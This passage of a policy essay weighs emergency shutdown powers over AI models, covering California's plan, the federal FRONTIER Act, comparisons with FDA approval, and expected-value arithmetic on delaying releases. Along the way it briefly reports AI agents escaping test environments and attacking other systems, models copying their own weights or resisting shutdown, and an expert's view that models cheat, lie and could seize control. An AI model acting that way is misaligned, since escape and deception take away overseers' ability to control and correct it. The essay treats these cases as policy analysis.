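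The other main proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Each quarter, companies would report how much of their computing power they devote to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. State-licensed evaluators would check companies throughout the training and use of their AI systems. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident.

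The legislature was due to return on December 7. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", but Wiblin points out that his statement did not mention the cap. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, though lawmakers could make it effective at once with a two-thirds vote. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended. If a special session ended in March, officials could first use the power around June 2027. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible that summer.

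Companies may also challenge the law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that the shutdown power denies them due process, that the rules restrict free speech, or that California is regulating activity outside its borders. A law written for the purpose would still be easier to defend than the June order. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who found Lutnick's letter legally shaky, called the California report "excellent" and singled out its guidance on shutdown orders, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

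### What Washington proposes

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). A new under secretary would license independent organizations to assess the companies. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to maintain ways to shut down their systems.

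Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House on a combined package in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. That would probably displace much of California's plan, which covers training as well as use. Wiblin has heard in Washington that Congress will not override state laws before its new members arrive in January.

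The Trump administration has not asked for a shutdown power. Its Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to report. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk and did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks, and its leaders have said they won't tolerate delayed notification. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will consider whether to make these warnings compulsory.

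These plans differ more than their similar wording suggests. California is seeking powers to stop a model and to limit research. The House bill would let one cabinet member stop development, and the task force might not recommend either approach.

### Would an "FDA for AI" fill a graveyard?

Matthew Mittelsteadt, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics of AI regulation, have warned that an agency approving AI models would repeat the FDA's mistakes. On this view, officials would hold back models to avoid blame for a disaster, and people would die for lack of medicines and safety improvements that nobody knew AI could have produced. Thierer and Chilson made their case in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023).

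The possible losses are large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he entered the field because he thought AI would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. But a three-month delay to a model would delay a cure by three months only if researchers could make none of the same progress with the previous model. If they could make half of it, the loss would be about half as large. The drug would still need years of clinical trials. The loss would therefore be harder to trace than the one Friedman described, because the patient would be waiting for a drug that somebody might have discovered with a model that officials had delayed years earlier.

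Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of the FDA's reputation explains some of its caution, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly.

- Regulators would struggle to define the product. A pill has a fixed formula, but a company can retrain a model after release, and customers can connect it to tools its developer never tested.
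- Nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, or even what all of those harms are. A drug trial measures how often side effects occur among patients like those who will take the drug. Testers can't draw a similar sample of future attacks.
- The harm can spread to people who never used the product, whereas most of a drug's risk falls on the patient who takes it.
- Responsibility is divided among developers, cloud providers, businesses that adapt models and the people who use them.

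They don't reject approval permanently, arguing that what governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods might solve some of these problems. Approval would fit best where officials can define a product and run tests that predict its harm. Testing whether a model can break into a given type of computer system comes fairly close to this, but testing whether it will try to escape human control does not, because a model may behave differently outside the laboratory.

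The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, drew a more encouraging lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Like Carpenter, it stressed that the FDA makes companies produce information. It also pointed out that the FDA evaluates whether products are effective as well as safe. Claims about the benefits of AI seldom face a comparable test, and a critic who counts the deaths caused by delay must assume those benefits are real.

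California's plan calls for evidence but doesn't require approval for each new model. Evaluators would keep examining a company while it released products, so a slow evaluation would not automatically keep a model off the market. But if a company couldn't prove it was following the rules, a court could require that proof before the company developed any more models, which would be closer to a licence.

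### Inaction under a shutdown power

Since 1962, a drug has stayed off the market until the FDA approves it. Under a shutdown power, an AI model would stay on the market until officials act, so hesitating would amount to choosing release. Equally timid officials could therefore make opposite decisions under the two systems.

An official with the power to shut down AI models would be in nearly the reverse of the FDA reviewer's position. Suppose he hears that a popular model may be helping hackers attack hospitals. If he orders a shutdown and the report is wrong, the company, its investors and millions of users will know whom to blame. If he waits and an attack follows, people may blame him, but only if they learn that he had been warned. An official with no warning on file would therefore have little reason to look for one.

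A written warning changes officials' incentives again, as it did for Gerald Ford in 1976 and perhaps for the officials who heard about Fable 5. California's faster reporting would produce many more such warnings, because a company would have to report any loss of control within two days, even if nobody was hurt. The reports would give officials better information, but investigators could also find them later. Officials who received hundreds of reports might start issuing orders to protect themselves or, if the incidents nearly always proved harmless, stop reading the reports carefully.

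### Blame for a disaster and blame for losing a race

Newsom's record suggests that visible incidents strongly influence politicians. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to build a shutdown mechanism and hire outside auditors. He asked for similar measures in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Kefauver's drug bill had also been stuck until thalidomide. Newsom may have changed his mind because models were far more capable by 2026 and the danger was no longer hypothetical. But he is also a likely presidential candidate, and even before the incidents about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety tests, according to Wiblin.

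Federal officials work for a president who has called demands for a slowdown a conspiracy. Clayton gave their argument in October when he said that "the risk of not being first is high." He added that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). An official who believes this, or whose employer does, can expect blame for holding back an American company. If a Chinese company then released a better model, journalists could report the product, its release date and a list of American restrictions.

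In the first section's formula, v is the weight of blame for delay. Unseen cures and computer defences push v towards zero, while a visible race with China can push it well above 1. These pressures could affect different officials at the same time. A governor of California might fear an attack by a model from his own state, while a commerce secretary might fear losing to China. The same evidence could then lead the governor to order a shutdown and the secretary to oppose it.

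The race argument can also be correct on its merits. A pause in California or the United States might increase the danger if it merely moved development to less careful companies abroad. The argument is weaker against switching off one malfunctioning model for a few days, since a lead that disappears in a week had little value. Clayton's remark was about the country's overall position and does not rule out a short, well-supported order.

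### When the possible harm is enormous

Suppose an AI product, like the imaginary drug in the first section, prevents 1,000 deaths a month if it is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes H deaths a month, and H can be far higher than the drug's 250. Using the same formula, the table shows how sure officials must be that the product is safe, first if they count every death equally and then if the public blames them for only one in ten deaths from delay.

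| Deaths a month if the product is unsafe | Threshold, every death counted | Threshold, one in ten deaths from delay blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Blame changes the decision over a wide range of probabilities for the drug in the first row, but only between 99.9% and 99.99% in the last row. There, an official who cares only about his career and one who cares only about saving lives would both hold back a product that is 95% likely to be safe. Extreme caution about a possible catastrophe is therefore poor evidence of the bias that Friedman described.

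The formula can also be abused. If H is the whole world population, about 8 billion, officials should release a product that saves 1,000 people only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 8 million. By the rule of thumb used for vaccine trials, showing that would take about 24 million independent tests without a disaster. Nobody can run that many, so an official who accepted any claim that a product could end the world would block everything, even ordinary software. The argument for strong caution requires a plausible account of how a particular system could cause a catastrophe, and some evidence that the system has the abilities to do so.

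Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's AI testing center who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, offers such an account. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He thinks there would be a roughly even chance of AI systems seizing control if companies built them as fast and as easily as they could. This is one expert's judgement, and unlike an estimate of a drug's side effects, it can't be checked against past cases.

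### Counting the deaths from waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Under many of his assumptions, a high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

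The disagreement over delay depends on how much waiting would reduce the chance of catastrophe, as a simple calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is the assumption most favorable to speed. A year's delay would then lead to at most 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, waiting a year saves lives on balance when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

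If an AI takeover would kill everyone, a year of careful work that lowered the risk from Christiano's 50% to 40% would save an expected 800 million lives, more than 13 times the 60 million lost by waiting. If a takeover would kill one person in ten, the expected gain would fall to 80 million, only slightly more than the loss. Even if a takeover would kill everyone, the risk might fall by only half a percentage point if rival developers continued while one country waited. The pause would then save an expected 40 million lives and lose 60 million, making it the largest wrongful delay in history. People who also count future generations would accept a much longer wait, since a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing.

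These figures come from invented assumptions, but the important variable is how much safer the technology becomes in a year. Amodei says the chance of disaster depends on how companies train and test their systems, and he rejects the idea that it is fixed. If he is right, a pause can save many lives when companies spend it on testing, but saves none when they spend it waiting for paperwork. Carpenter's argument about drugs leads to the same distinction.

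### Access that officials can withdraw

Most leading American models run on computers their developers control or rent, and people use them over the internet. Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can download and run a copy. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report, says California's officials concede that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. A shutdown order can bind the company that published the weights, but the company can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

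Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets criminals kill 10,000 people a month. Without the flaw, it saves 1,000 lives a month. Testers could find out in one month whether the flaw exists, so waiting for them loses an expected 950 lives. If the company releases the model now on its own computers and withdraws it within three days of the first signs of trouble, a flaw would kill about 1,000 people. The expected loss is 50 lives, so immediate release is better. If the company publishes the weights instead, criminals may keep using them for two years, until defences improve. A flaw would then kill 240,000 people, an expected loss of 12,000, so waiting is better.

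Even when the model and the evidence are the same, officials should demand much stronger evidence before a company publishes the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, and can be relaxed if the developer can switch the model off. The same reasoning supports a limited release, in which the company keeps the weights while outsiders test the model. The federal framework reportedly exempts open models, which conflicts with this reasoning.

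Withdrawal is less reliable than the example assumes. Hackers could steal the weights, or a model could copy them to another computer, and the developer could then no longer withdraw the model, as if it had published the weights. An attack may also be over before anyone notices. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that detection depends mainly on developers, with little checking by outsiders. California's requirement to rehearse shutdowns is valuable because it tests the ability to withdraw a model, on which the safety of early release depends. Officials could give companies that pass such tests more freedom to release models quickly.

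### Staff and triggers ready beforehand

Past cases, especially the CDC's understaffed test laboratory in 2020, suggest that the most useful preparation is to hire testers before an emergency. California would face a similar shortage if it passed its law quickly. Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading company in depth, and the legislature still has to fund the agencies that would license the evaluators and act on their findings. If the capacity explanation is right, a shutdown power without testers would lead to long suspensions, because officials couldn't quickly find out that an alarm was false.

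Testers also need independence from the companies they judge. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can continue the work. The California report suggests that the state might assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them. That would remove one reason for leniency, although evaluators might then worry about pleasing the state.

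Officials should also decide in advance what evidence would justify an order. In 1976 nobody answered Russell Alexander's question about when to switch from vaccinating to stockpiling, and the programme continued while the evidence for it weakened. RAND finds that there are still no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes the proposals in Congress and California for assuming that somebody can recognize an imminent catastrophe. A trigger might be that an agent has copied itself outside its developer's control and the developer can't stop it within an hour. Officials would still need some discretion, because such rules would miss some unforeseen dangers. But a published trigger would let them explain why they had not acted on a weaker alarm.

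In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for similar preparation on a larger scale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes their letter as asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity doesn't commit a government to using it. It requires some money and staff now, and is most valuable if the danger arrives faster than governments can hire.

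### Deadlines, expiry dates and reasons

The deadlines that came with user fees showed the danger of forcing a decision before reviewers are ready. A shutdown order poses a slightly different problem, because the model is already off while officials deliberate. California's plan would require officials to lift an order once the danger had passed, but the officials who issued it would also decide when that was. They would risk much more blame for lifting it too soon than for waiting another week.

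With an expiry date, an emergency order would end if officials did nothing, instead of continuing. It might lapse after seven days unless they renewed it with a fresh statement of the evidence. Lutnick's June order had no such limit, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) notes that even when the Commerce Department withdrew it, the department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". An order might expire while a threat continued, but that risk seems small because officials with good evidence could easily renew it. The law could also allow a longer first period for a model that had resisted shutdown. Routine renewal is a more likely problem, with officials copying the same paragraph each week. Requiring a judge to approve the second renewal would make that harder.

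Published reasons would help with that problem too. When officials resumed the Johnson and Johnson vaccine in 2021, outsiders could check the numbers behind the decision and see where they were weak. In June 2026 they could check very little. Officials could not publish evidence about AI that would show criminals how to repeat an attack, but they could publish the type of harm, their estimate of its probability, what they had tested and what would make them lift the order. The company and the court could see the rest. California would require an investigation after each order, and that investigation could release more once the weakness had been fixed.

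### An office that counts both kinds of death

The CDC's 2021 tables of clots caused and COVID-19 deaths prevented are the best example for an office that estimates the harm of delay. Before each renewal of an order, the office would ask which hospitals, companies and researchers had lost the use of an AI model, how good their substitutes were, and how the delay would harm them. If the model had been helping to find security holes in hospital software, the office could count the holes found in the month before the order and estimate how many were now going unfound. It should estimate the harm the order prevented with the same care.

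The Super Intelligence Force comes closest to this job, since its report must cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation as well as the risks of AI. But its leaders answer to a president who has already said that regulation should not stifle the technology. A regulator whose budget depended on finding dangers would have the opposite problem. An independent office, perhaps modelled on a budget forecaster, would be more credible if it published its methods and later checked whether its estimates were right.

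Better numbers would not remove every bias. Many of Ritov and Baron's students opposed a vaccine that would save lives on balance, even though they knew the exact numbers. Estimates for AI would be far less certain than those for vaccines, and advocates on both sides could demand numbers that suited them, as hydroxychloroquine's supporters might have done in 2020. The office would do the most good in ordinary cases, where a model has been off for two weeks, testers have found nothing, and the people harmed by the delay have no other way to get officials' attention.
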